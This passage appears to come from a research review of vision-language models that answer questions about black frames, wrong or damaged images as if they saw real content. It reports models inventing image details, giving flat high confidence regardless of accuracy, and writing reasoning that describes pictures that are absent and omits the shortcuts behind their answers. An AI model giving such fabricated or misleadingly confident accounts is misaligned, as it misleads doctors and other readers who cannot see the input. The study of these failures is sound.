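Ahmed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same evidence instruction, but with black frames and wrong images attached, and it had the opposite effect. They also tried an instruction to answer directly. The table shows the mirage rate in percent. Each figure is based on 500 questions, and each overall rate on 1,500.

| Prompt | Black frame | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Overall |
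|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Rely on the visual evidence | 52.8 | 29.8 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Answer directly | 99.8 | 85.2 | 84.8 | 89.9 |

An instruction to rely on visual evidence may work differently when there is an image to inspect. A model given a black frame can report that it is black, whereas a model given no image has only the instruction's suggestion that one exists. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in their models, questions and judges. Ahmed and colleagues tested one small open-weight model, while Asadi and colleagues tested large commercial ones. Giving one model the same instruction with a missing image and then with a black one would show whether the explanation is right. Until then, there is no good basis for assuming that the instruction makes answers safer.

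### Formats that leave no room to decline

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was told to "directly answer the question based on the image", to give only the letter if there were options, and not to explain. With this instruction, it answered 499 of the 500 questions about black frames as though the frame supported the answer.

The instruction could have doubled the overall rate in two ways. It may make a model answer when it would otherwise have declined, or it may remove a warning from an answer that the model would have given anyway. The judge would count "B" alone as a mirage, but not "The image is black, but the most likely option is B", which acknowledges the problem. The user is misled in both cases, but if only the warning was lost, letting the model write one extra sentence might restore it. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the three demands separately. In a version of the model that they had trained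 to decline, the instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

Many benchmarks go further and forbid any reply except one of the given choices. For five of the six benchmarks on which Asadi and colleagues measured accuracy without images, the prompt included the sentence "You MUST select exactly one answer." For the sixth, VQA-RAD, the model had to answer yes-or-no questions with only "Yes" or "No". A model could not decline to answer without disobeying the prompt. Such prompts can measure how many questions a model can answer from the text, but not whether it would have answered them if it had been free to decline.

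Adding an option such as "cannot be determined" lets a model decline within the format, but whether the model chooses it may depend on the option's position in the list, as it did for MedGemma on black retinal frames.

### Checking a statement against a black frame

*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) used a format that should make declining easy. In visual entailment, a model receives an image and a statement and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means the image shows the statement to be true, "contradiction" means the image conflicts with it, and "neutral" means the image doesn't contain enough information to decide. The task doesn't assume that the statement is true, so the model can reject the statement and still answer the question.

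They gave Llama-3.2-11B-Vision 14,740 statements about 1,000 everyday photographs, then repeated the test with randomly cropped photographs and with black frames. For a black frame, "neutral" is always the right label. The table shows how often the model chose each label, in percent. The rows don't all add up to 100, presumably because a few replies contained no valid label.

| Image | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
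|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 33.4 | 9.5 |
| Randomly cropped | 46.5 | 50.8 | 1.5 |
| Black frame | 84.2 | 14.7 | 0.8 |

The model chose "neutral" more often when the photograph was cropped, which is reasonable because cropping removes some of the evidence. When a black frame replaced the photograph, the model chose "neutral" less than half as often as it did with the original. The pattern was similar when the labels were listed in another order, with "neutral" chosen for 10.8% of the originals, 37.3% of the crops and 8.8% of the black frames. The model may be able to detect that a visible scene lacks something the statement mentions, yet accept the statement when there is no scene to compare it with.

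The model's explanations were worse than its labels. Given a black frame and the statement "2 basketball players", it wrote that the image showed two people "wearing basketball jerseys". For a statement that a man was indoors washing dishes, it described a person standing at a sink. In both cases the original photograph, which the model did not receive, contradicted the statement.

Here the wording clearly influenced what the model invented. The statement mentioned the players, and the model added the jerseys as evidence for them. The totals also suggest this influence. Of the 14,740 statements, 5,721 contradicted the original photograph. The model failed to choose "entailment" for only about 2,330 statements, so even if all of those were contradictory, it accepted nearly 3,400 others that contradicted the photograph. This is hard to explain if the model filled in one typical scene and checked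 each statement against it.

The order of the labels also affected the answers when the model had the real photographs. The model changed its label at least once across the six possible orders for just over half of the statements. Some of its tendency to answer "entailment" therefore comes from the format, as with MedGemma's options, and a label alone is weak evidence that the model hallucinated image content. Explanations that describe invented jerseys are stronger evidence, but Pitta and colleagues published such explanations as examples and didn't count how often they occurred. They also tested only one model, released in 2024, and ran each test once.

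For this model at least, removing the presupposition was not enough to prevent false confirmation. A user who sent it a black frame and asked it to check the statement "The man is washing dishes" would probably get the same false confirmation as one who asked what the man was washing.

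## Whether the model registers that the image is empty

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision confirmed that a black frame showed two basketball players. The model's internal states may have been much the same as they would be for a photograph, or they may have differed without preventing the answer. A better image encoder might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

Hong and Quan tried to separate these possibilities in nine open-weight models. For each of 1,000 questions, they compared the model's predictions for the original photograph with its predictions for a black frame. They left out commercial models because the method needs the probability of every possible next token.

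### Three tests with a black frame

If a black frame registers, the model should give a sentence such as "The image is completely black" a higher probability than it did with the photograph. Hong and Quan wrote six sentences, some describing an empty image and some admitting that the answer can't be determined. They fed each sentence to the model one token at a time and recorded the probability of each token. For a sentence **a** with n tokens, the score is the average log probability:

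S(**a** | I, **q**) = (1/n) × [log p(a₁ | I, **q**) + log p(a₂ | a₁, I, **q**) + … + log p(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁, I, **q**)]

Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD) is the largest increase in this score, among the six sentences, when the black frame replaces the photograph:

LAD = max over **a** of [S(**a** | black, **q**) − S(**a** | photo, **q**)]

The model counts as registering the blank image if the LAD is above 1.5, which means the tokens of the sentence have become more than about 4.5 times (e^1.5) as probable on average.

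The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) measures how much the predicted words change. At each position in the reply, it compares the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

divergence = Σ p(w | photo, **q**) × log [p(w | photo, **q**) ÷ p(w | black, **q**)], summed over all possible next tokens w

VNS averages the divergence over only the 30% of positions where it is largest, because many words in a reply hardly depend on the image. A reply with a VNS above 1.0 counts as depending on the image. In seven of the models, the largest change came at about the 11th token on average, in replies that averaged 37 tokens.

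The remaining test is whether the model commits to an answer about the black frame or declines, as judged from its reply.

Suppose a photograph shows a red car and the question is what colour it is. When a black frame replaces the photograph, the typical probability of each token in "The image is completely black" rises from 5% to 40%. LAD is then

ln(0.40 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.08

Suppose also that the model gives "red" 90% and "blue" 10% with the photograph, but "red" 20% and "blue" 80% with the black frame. Counting only that word, VNS is

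0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.15

Both scores pass their thresholds. If the model replies "The car is blue", it has made up a colour even though the black frame registered and changed its prediction.

### Four classes of response

In the tests, each combination of a model and a question falls into one of four classes. The shares below cover all 9,000 combinations and add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

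| Class | Blank registers | Predicted words change | Reply | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | No | Not considered | Either | 5.6 |
| Language Shortcut | Yes | No | Either | 18.6 |
| Visual Sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Commits | 28.1 |
| Robust Refusal | Yes | Yes | Declines | 47.8 |

Hong and Quan use "sycophancy" only for committing to an answer after the model has registered that the image is blank. The word usually means telling users what they want to hear, but no user in this experiment states a preference or pressures the model. They suggest "visual akrasia" (acting against one's own better evidence) as an equally good name. Both names imply a motive that the tests don't measure.

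In Hong and Quan's counts, the nine models gave about 4,190 invented or unsupported answers about black frames. About 60% were Visual Sycophancy, 28% were Language Shortcuts and 12% were Perceptual Blindness. By these tests, the black frame had changed the model's prediction in most of these cases. A Language Shortcut isn't always a fabrication, since the model declined to answer in 505 of the 1,672 cases in that class, which the 28% excludes.

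Models with similar rates of answering can fall into different classes. The table gives the percentage of each model's 1,000 questions in each class.

| Model | Perceptual Blindness | Language Shortcut | Visual Sycophancy | Robust Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 42.8 | 25.2 | 31.9 | 0.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 5.3 | 14.8 | 71.8 | 8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.6 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 46.9 |
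| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.0 | 29.7 | 4.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 98.0 |

Molmo2 and Pixtral both answered more than 90% of the questions about black frames, but Pixtral usually registered that the frame was black, while Molmo2 often did not. When Hong and Quan asked Molmo2 whether a car in front of a hill looked white and large, it answered "Yes" for the photograph, the black frame, noise and an unrelated picture. This was a clear Language Shortcut, with an LAD of 2.14 and a VNS of only 0.01. Pixtral also has cases of Perceptual Blindness. When asked why someone would use "this bag", it described an open suitcase when given the photograph, but answered "To hold your lunch" when given a black frame, with an LAD of 0.02.

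Pixtral and LLaVA-NeXT are the best evidence that registering a blank image is not enough to stop a model from answering. Their average LADs are almost the same, at 3.12 and 3.02, but Pixtral answered 91% of the time and LLaVA-NeXT 14%.

The classes also explain how Visual Sycophancy could become more common in larger Qwen2.5-VL models even though they answered less often overall. Language Shortcuts dropped from 27.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 4.7% in the 72-billion-parameter model. Some of the questions that left that class moved to Robust Refusal, which rose to 55.2%, and others to Visual Sycophancy, which rose to 40.1%. The larger model's predictions depended more on the image, which produced both more refusals and more visually sycophantic answers.

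### How much the scores can show

The exact shares depend on the thresholds Hong and Quan chose. They set the VNS threshold close to the 25th percentile of all scores, so roughly a quarter of cases would fall below it whatever the models did. Raising it from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers Visual Sycophancy from 35.8% to 14.7%. The LAD threshold affects that class less, but raising it from 0.5 to 2.5 increases Perceptual Blindness from 0.1% to 20.7%. Molmo2's average LAD is 1.58, barely above the LAD threshold, so its 42.8% is especially sensitive to that choice.

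The thresholds don't transfer well to other questions either. On HallusionBench, a test with charts, tables and figures, Pixtral's share of Perceptual Blindness doubled to 10.5% under the same thresholds.

A high LAD also doesn't mean the model was close to declining. Hong and Quan supply the beginning of each sentence, so the model only has to give the next word a higher probability. In a six-token sentence, if only the probability of "black" rose, from 1 in 100,000 to 90%, LAD would be 1.9, enough to pass. The model might still never begin such a sentence by itself.

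Results with single sentences confirm that LAD mostly reflects how the model describes the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only "The image is completely black" reproduces 99.8% of the original classes, while using only "I cannot determine the answer from this image" puts 96.3% of the cases in Perceptual Blindness. The second result may arise because these models don't decline in those words, rather than because Qwen2.5-VL-7B fails to register that it cannot answer. The same sentence puts 81.3% of Qwen3-VL-8B's cases in Perceptual Blindness, even though that model declines for nearly all black frames.

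LAD also partly measures the behaviour it should help to explain, because a model that usually responds to a black frame by saying that it is black will give that sentence a high probability.

Even so, the scores track human judgments of the replies. Two annotators coded 150 cases without seeing the scores or model names. When a reply that acknowledged a problem with the image is compared with one that didn't, the first has the higher LAD about 88% of the time. VNS is less accurate at separating changed or missing answers from unchanged ones, at about 75%.

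### The error in the earlier versions

The 4,299 refusals that Hong and Quan first counted as fabrications came from a comparison of two likelihoods. Their Competition Score was

CS = S(model's own reply | black, **q**) − S(best refusal sentence | black, **q**)

The researchers treated any positive score as Visual Sycophancy, even when the reply was a refusal. The model built its reply by taking the most probable token at each step, so the reply would almost always score higher than a sentence they had written. For example, "The image you provided is completely black" would count as a fabrication for scoring higher than "The image is completely black".

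Of the 6,828 cases that passed the LAD and VNS thresholds, 6,827 had a positive Competition Score. The test was almost certain to produce this result, and it put Visual Sycophancy at 75.9% and Robust Refusal at 0%.

The corrected version uses the judge's reading of the reply and keeps the Competition Score only as a description. Hong and Quan recalculated the results from saved records. LAD and VNS stayed the same, but one conclusion reversed. The earlier versions had found that more accurate models showed more Visual Sycophancy, with a rank correlation of +0.60 across the nine models, whereas the corrected results show less Visual Sycophancy in more accurate models, with a correlation of −0.65.

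### What a linear probe can read

LAD and VNS are computed from a model's output probabilities, while Hong and Quan's classifiers are linear probes trained on its internal states. A linear probe multiplies each number in a state by a weight, adds the results, and predicts one of two classes depending on whether the total passes a threshold. Hong and Quan trained a separate probe for each layer on that layer's state at the last text token, using 1,000 photographs and 1,000 black-frame inputs.

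Probes on the best layer reached at least 99% accuracy in every model, and in eight of the nine models, probes on every layer reached at least 99.6%. Probes trained on noise also reached 99%. When Hong and Quan assigned random labels to the states from real photographs, no layer exceeded 53% in the three models they tested, so the probes could not separate arbitrary groups.

The probe on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision started at 19% accuracy and reached 100% by the fourth layer, which fits a design in which extra layers bring in the image. Hong and Quan call 19% chance, though guessing would score 50%. The score was probably lower because, before the image has any effect, the model's states for a question are the same whether it comes with a photograph or a black frame. A probe that has learned the label of one copy will then give the other copy the same label, which is wrong.

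"Perceptual Blindness" is a misleading name. Hong and Quan describe it as an encoder failure that makes the two inputs indistinguishable, but their probes could distinguish them almost perfectly in Molmo2, the model with most of these cases. Information about the black frame had reached the language model but hadn't made the six sentences much more probable.

Information that a probe can read may have no influence on the answer. Suppose an internal state contains two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the model answers "yes" exactly when h₁ is positive. If h₂ is 1 for every black frame and 0 for every photograph, a probe can identify the black frames perfectly by reading h₂, but changing h₂ would never change the answer.

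Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by patching, which means copying part of its internal state from a run with one image into a run with another, and checking whether the reply changes. Hong and Quan didn't do this, but they cite a 2026 study by Genpei Zhang that did. In that study, probes could often recover the correct answer from the middle layers of models that answered wrongly, but patching revealed no causal effect.

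All nine models contain readable information that the frame is black, yet their rates of answering range from 1.1% to 99.4%.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. A black frame is much darker and more uniform than an everyday photograph, and noise has an unusual texture. A probe could use those differences without detecting whether the model registers that the image contains no evidence. A harder test would include night scenes and photographs of blank walls, which look nearly empty but still contain enough information to answer some questions.

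### Mirage Probes

*Mirage Probes*, published in June 2026, examines whether the internal states of a model given the correct image reveal if its answer depended on that image.

The researchers compared the model's replies with and without the image. They labelled the reply with the image "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts). They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the reply without the image expressed uncertainty or said the image was needed. They left out the remaining cases as ambiguous.

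These labels are proxies, and either can be wrong. A model that reads an X-ray correctly gets the mirage-like label if it would have guessed the same finding from the question alone. Models that decline without an image may still ignore one they receive, as Gemma-4-26B seems to show: it always declined when the X-ray was missing but often answered when it received noise.

To keep a probe from succeeding by recognising the topic, the researchers built matched pairs. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question four times without changing its meaning. If the five versions produced both mirage and non-mirage replies, the researchers paired one of each, with the same image and nearly the same question. They did this for Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B on three benchmarks. They dropped a third model and a fourth benchmark because these produced too few non-mirage replies.

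The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The text baseline classifies replies by their words. The ordinary probe uses the internal states for the reply with the image. The difference probe subtracts the states without the image from the states with it.

| Model and benchmark | Text baseline | Ordinary probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
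| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 61.9 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 57.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 |
| Ovis, MedXpertQA | 66.7 | 68.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 59.1 | 72.0 | 96.0 |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 54.8 | 57.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, MedXpertQA | 45.5 | 57.2 | 76.2 |

The ordinary probe does better than guessing, but often not by much. *Mirage Probes* claims that this probe beats the text baseline on the matched pairs in every setting, but in an appendix, a probe on one type of layer scored 63.3% for Ovis on MedXpertQA, below the baseline's 66.7%. That dataset has only 18 training examples, so both figures are unreliable. On the larger datasets without matched pairs, the text baseline beat the ordinary probe overall for both models, by 75.7% to 71.4% for Ovis and 72.8% to 59.0% for Qwen.

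The paper reports somewhat higher test scores for probes on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the sequence. These are the best scores across all heads and layers, so luck probably inflates them.

The difference probe's scores look much better, but it has an advantage the text baseline lacks. The researchers recorded the model's internal states after it had answered, with its reply included in the input. The difference probe therefore seems to receive information from both replies, and the labels came from comparing those replies. If the reply without the image said "I cannot see the X-ray", the probe could detect the refusal and recover the label. A program given both replies could reproduce every label without using the model's internal states.

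Ahmed and colleagues ran the released code on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but labelled each case by whether the image was valid or was blank or wrong. A randomly chosen invalid case ranked above a valid one 89.7% of the time. The figure rose to 93.2% when they used the same reply in the runs with and without the image, so that differences in wording couldn't reveal the label. Information about whether an image is valid is therefore still present under this control, but nobody has shown the same for the mirage labels.

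### Answering from text or from a false image

*Mirage Probes* proposes that models produce mirages either by answering directly from the text ("textual bias") or by answering from a false internal picture (a "spurious image"). Removing predictable questions from training might stop the textual shortcuts but leave the false pictures.

The main evidence is that the probes work best on VQA-RAD. There, 98% of the mirage-like replies came from questions that GPT-5-mini judged a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. The researchers suggest that VQA-RAD contains mostly false-image mirages, while the other two contain a mixture that makes the probes work less well.

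If so, training a separate probe on each kind of question should improve accuracy. The researchers trained probes on only the questions that needed an image or only those that didn't, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. On the questions that needed an image, the probe trained on the other kind did slightly better than the one trained on those questions. The researchers conclude that people and models differ in which questions they need an image for. That is possible, but we would also expect this result if the two mechanisms didn't exist.

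They then introduced the Prior Harnessing Index, which measures how much the question text raises the probability of the correct answer a*:

PHI = log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average index was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA. The negative value means that, on average, the VQA-RAD questions made the correct answer less probable. Mirage-like replies on VQA-RAD also tended to have a lower index (r = −0.36).

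But this index can't separate the two mechanisms, because it measures the combined effect of everything the text triggers. If the question led the model to construct a false image, that image would also affect p(a* | question). VQA-RAD differs from the rest of the benchmarks in other ways, including its free-form and yes-or-no questions, which could make replies easier to classify.

*Mirage Probes* presents the two mechanisms as findings in its abstract, and its subtitle in the ICML 2026 conference listing is "Selective Construction of False Images". But the body of the paper rightly calls the split a hypothesis that needs causal tests. One such test would look for internal features that normally indicate a particular finding on an X-ray, check whether they appear when the model invents that finding, and remove them to see whether the answer changes.

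### Where the model settles on answering or declining

*Mirage Probes* found no mirage signal in the image encoder or the projector. This result was almost inevitable with the matched pairs, because both members of a pair have the same image, and an encoder that processes the image without the question will give the same output for both. The result is therefore little evidence that the problem arises in the language model.

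Ahmed and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training one part of a model at a time. They trained an adapter in the language model to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Separately, they trained the projector to match questions with their correct images, without teaching it to decline. The table gives mirage rates in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 390 questions.

| Training | Black frame | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field |
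|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 33.1 | 24.4 |
| Adapter only | 0.3 | 20.8 | 5.4 |
| Projector only | 63.1 | 86.9 | 89.7 |
| Projector, then adapter | 0.0 | 21.5 | 4.4 |
| Adapter, then projector | 0.0 | 72.6 | 74.4 |

The adapter alone almost eliminated mirages on black frames, so the original encoder and projector must already have supplied enough information to recognise those frames. The adapter changed how the language model responded to that information. Other changes to the language model can fail, as Hong and Quan's two attempts at preference training did.

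Training the projector last eliminated most of the model's refusals to answer on wrong images but none on black frames. Ahmed and colleagues reason that the adapter had learned to interpret the projector's earlier output, and that recognising a black frame requires no image content. They conclude that whether the model answers or declines depends on how the language model maps the image representation to a response.

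The reversal is weaker evidence than the table suggests. After the projector training, only 33% of replies about wrong images from the same field contained a substantive answer, and only 20% of replies about images from another field did. The scoring rule also counts garbled replies as mirages. Asked where a conference took place, one model with only the projector trained replied ",metamodel". Retraining the projector also damaged correct answers: on ten training examples, the model's loss rose from 0.33 to 2.61 on correct answers and from 0.02 to 1.68 on refusals. Much of the effect may therefore be general damage to the model's output, including its refusals.

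This comparison also used one model and one training run. In a larger evaluation of 15 combinations of model and training run, training the projector last gave a higher mirage rate than training the adapter last in ten combinations and a lower rate in the other five. For Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, the rate was 7.6% with the projector last and 12.2% with the adapter last.

In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained the projector to make the correct answer more probable with the right image than with four wrong ones. Each image v received the score

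log p(a | q, v) − log p(a | q, blank)

On 64 training examples, the right image ranked first 94% of the time after training, up from 75%. The mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%, according to the judge that reads only the reply. The second term is the same for all five images, so it cancels out when the training compares them, and the training does nothing to change how the model responds to a blank image. A model can therefore get better at identifying which image supports an answer without learning to decline when no image does.

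If the remaining mirages occurred because models were poor at telling valid images from wrong ones, models that separated the two more clearly should have had fewer mirages. Across 13 of the trained models, the rank correlation between separation and mirage rate had the expected sign but was weak (−0.36), and its uncertainty range included zero. Four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B separated the images almost equally well, yet their mirage rates on wrong images from the same field ranged from 15.5% to 35.4%.

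Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not establish causally where in the model the choice between answering and refusing arises. An adapter in a later layer can compensate for a problem in an earlier one, so its position need not be where the failure began. Their adapter changed both the representation and the response. After training, linear probes could better separate valid from invalid images in the state from which the model begins its reply. Patching states from a black-frame run into a photograph run, layer by layer, could show where the reply switches from an answer to a refusal.

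## What a reader can tell from the report, with medical examples

A probe can detect from a model's internal states that a frame was black, but the people and programs that rely on the answer don't have those states, and often don't have the image either. A doctor reads the finished radiology report, and an accounting program receives the total that a model copied from an invoice. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the person checking such output, if there is one, never saw the model's input. Checking is then easy only if the output shows that the evidence was missing.

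A reader with only one report can look at the model's stated confidence and reasoning, but can't compare the report with a reply given without the image, as *Mirage Probes* did.

### Stated confidence on damaged pictures

A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about blurred photographs with an average confidence of 85%, and 40 of the answers are right. A reader who trusted the stated confidence would expect 15 errors, but the model made 60.

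Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|, summed over all bins

Say the model gave 50 of its 100 answers with 90% confidence and got 22 of them right (44%), and gave the other 50 with 80% confidence and got 18 right (36%). The ECE is then

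0.5 × |44 − 90| + 0.5 × |36 − 80| = 45 percentage points

*Know What You do not Know*, the study with the blurred bridge in Kyoto, appeared at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in May 2025. Borszukovszki and two colleagues measured the calibration of GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on 36 easy questions about everyday photographs and 29 deliberately tricky ones about scenes from Japan. They added noise, blur or JPEG compression to every picture at five strengths and asked each model to state an answer and its confidence. They checked the answers by hand.

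On the easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy for every model and every kind and strength of damage. As the damage increased, accuracy fell slightly and confidence stayed about the same. Calibration error rose clearly with noise but only a little with blur and compression. On the tricky questions, calibration error rose with all three.

When asked what was on the sheep in the clear photograph, GPT-4V correctly named an ear tag, with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it replied that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. A reader could not tell from the confidence score that the second answer was wrong.

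GPT-4V had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the three models, perhaps partly because it declined to answer more often when pictures were blurred. The researchers left refusals out of the accuracy and confidence figures, so a model that declined the worst pictures avoided the errors it would probably have made on them. That is fair, but it means the ECE covers only the answers a model gave. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because on noisy pictures with easy questions the three models declined about equally often and GPT-4V still had the lowest ECE.

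*Know what you don't know*, Borszukovszki's bachelor's thesis behind the paper, describes a harder test in which the models had to count things in 13 pictures, such as a flock of more than 250 birds, and give a range that they were 95% sure contained the true number. A calibrated model's range would contain it 19 times out of 20. Most of the time, fewer than a quarter of the ranges did, even with undamaged pictures. The models' best guesses were often close, but the ranges around them were far too narrow. One picture showed bamboo whose trunks were hidden, so no one could have counted the trees. Over 208 attempts each, GPT-4V declined nine times, Gemini twice and Claude never.

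The thesis also suggests why noise caused the most trouble. The models often recognised blur, but they were less likely to recognise noise as damage. They sometimes mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting, which is made up of small dots of colour. A model that mistakes noise for part of a painting may not lower its confidence to account for the damage.

With only 36 easy pictures, one answer changes a model's accuracy by almost three points, so small differences between the models mean little. The models are also old now, but two more recent sets of experiments found the same flat confidence in newer open-weight models.

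### A number that never changes

A reader who has to decide which answers to check needs wrong answers to receive lower confidence than right ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that attaches 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence scores don't help the reader find the 10% that are wrong. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two groups, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

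With open-weight models, researchers can compare the stated number with the probabilities that the model gave to its own words, averaged over the answer.

Ferdous (2026) made this comparison in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, using 100 photographs of food, each with four dishes to choose from. He damaged the pictures in six ways that imitate a bad phone photo, including motion blur, glare and darkness, each at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. In the darkest pictures its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, no better than guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 87%. A second small model, SmolVLM, usually gave the name of a dish without a confidence number, however Ferdous phrased the request.

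He reports that word probabilities separated Qwen2-VL-2B's right and wrong answers far better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.92 compared with 0.49 on clear photographs. That evidence is much weaker than it looks, because the model answered 99 of the 100 photographs correctly. The 0.92 means only that its one wrong answer had a lower word probability than 92% of the right ones. The same problem affects the results for slight darkness and strong rotation, where the difference between the two signals also seemed statistically reliable. The darkest pictures gave the best measurement because they produced 78 errors, and there the word probabilities scored only 0.62, with an uncertainty range that included 0.5.

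*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a companion paper, repeated the test with a larger model and with compressed models, whose weights take up less memory. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 90.4 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, compressed | 88.8 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, compressed | 93.5 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

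The larger model's stated confidence improved a little, but it was still close to chance in every dark condition, between 0.51 and 0.56. Its word probabilities remained informative even for the darkest pictures. When Ferdous set a cut-off that let through 90% of the model's answers on clear photographs, it let through 39% of the answers on the darkest ones, and all of those were right. Since 80% of the model's answers to the darkest pictures were correct, the cut-off must also have held back about 41 right answers in every 100, along with the 20 wrong ones.

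For Qwen2-VL-2B, the smallest model, the first paper reports 22% accuracy on the darkest pictures and the second reports 60%, although the model, dataset and damage appear to be the same. A change in the prompt or scoring may explain the difference, but neither figure deserves much trust until someone repeats the test. Both papers show the same general pattern, in which stated confidence barely changes and word probability is more informative.

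Rescaling the stated numbers doesn't solve the problem, because a correction can raise or lower a constant but can't make it vary with the picture. In the first paper, Ferdous fitted a correction on clear photographs that cut the calibration error there from 9 points to almost nothing. On the darkest pictures, the same correction raised the error from 65 points to 76.

Applying the good results for word probabilities to blank images would be risky. Every photograph in these tests contained the dish that the question asked about, and the model had to choose one of four names. A word's probability shows how strongly the model favours that word, whatever the reason. A model shown a black frame and asked the colour of a banana could give "yellow" a very high probability from its language prior alone. Most readers never get these probabilities. Borszukovszki and his colleagues asked the models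 for a number because the companies didn't make the token probabilities available.

### Reasoning about a picture that isn't there

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader might hope it would reveal a missing image, since a model that describes what it sees step by step should have nothing to describe.

Asadi and colleagues report the opposite. They found no noticeable difference between the descriptions their models wrote with an image and those written without one. The shortcut that had probably led to an answer seldom appeared in the models' reasoning, which instead described a picture from which that answer would follow. They illustrate this observation with examples. A firmer test would give readers a mix of reasoning produced with and without images and count how often they could tell the two apart.

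A model can infer the typical findings from a diagnosis without using an image. Once it has settled on pneumonia, it can describe how pneumonia looks on an X-ray, as any textbook does. Detail in a report is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture, even though a reader would normally take it as a sign of careful looking.

Doubts in the reasoning are more useful, if the reader can see them. The final confidence figure often leaves them out. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-4B and a version of it that other researchers had trained to state better-calibrated confidence. They searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", and found at least one in 22.5% of the original model's replies and 57.2% of the trained model's. They then measured the confidence the model would state just before each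 such phrase and at the end of the next sentence. The two values differed by no more than 2 points out of 100 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained model. Neither model's confidence tended to fall after a hesitation. In one example, the original model hesitated six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

A check that resolves the doubt should raise confidence, so the lack of a consistent drop is not an error in itself. Two other experiments are harder to explain this way. Yang and colleagues replaced the model's description of the picture with a substantially different one and kept the rest of the reasoning the same. The original model's confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons, and the trained model's hardly changed in between 82% and 90%. When they hid more of the reasoning from the model, its confidence fell slightly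 at first, but rose again once they had hidden all of it.

The questions were mostly mathematical and had valid images, so the results don't show how confidence behaves when the image is blank. They still give a reader good reason not to dismiss doubts in the text just because the stated confidence is high. They also suggest that training for calibration can bring confidence closer to accuracy on average while making it depend even less on what the model wrote about the picture.

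The best evidence on blank images comes from the human study Hong and Quan used to check their scores. For each of the 150 cases, the two readers noted whether the reply to the black frame gave any sign that something was wrong with the image. They agreed 97% of the time.

Both readers agreed on 25 of these replies in which the model committed to an answer even though Hong and Quan's tests indicated that it had registered the black frame. In 20 of the 25, the model answered directly without indicating that the image was blank. The paper originally reported this figure as 20 out of 45, before it was corrected.

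With only 25 replies, the true share could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%, given chance alone. Hong and Quan also chose the replies to cover different categories, so the share may not apply to any particular model. It is safer to say that such replies usually carry no warning than to rely on the 80% figure.

In another group of about 48 replies, the same tests indicated that the model had not registered the black frame. None of those replies mentioned a problem either, so the two kinds of failure look much alike to someone who sees only the replies. The study's two readers also had an advantage over most people, because they could see the black frame while they looked for warnings.

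### Sixty exam questions with blank pictures

An unfounded description could do the most harm in medicine, which also supplies some of the most detailed examples. Felizzi and colleagues gave their 60 questions from the Italian state exam to four models, ten times with the real images and ten times with blank placeholders. Each question had a written case history, a picture and five possible answers. About a quarter concerned the heart, and others covered skin, bones, the brain, the lungs and the gut. The last column converts the drop into a number of questions.

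| Model | Correct with real images (%) | Correct with blank images (%) | Drop (points) | Questions lost out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
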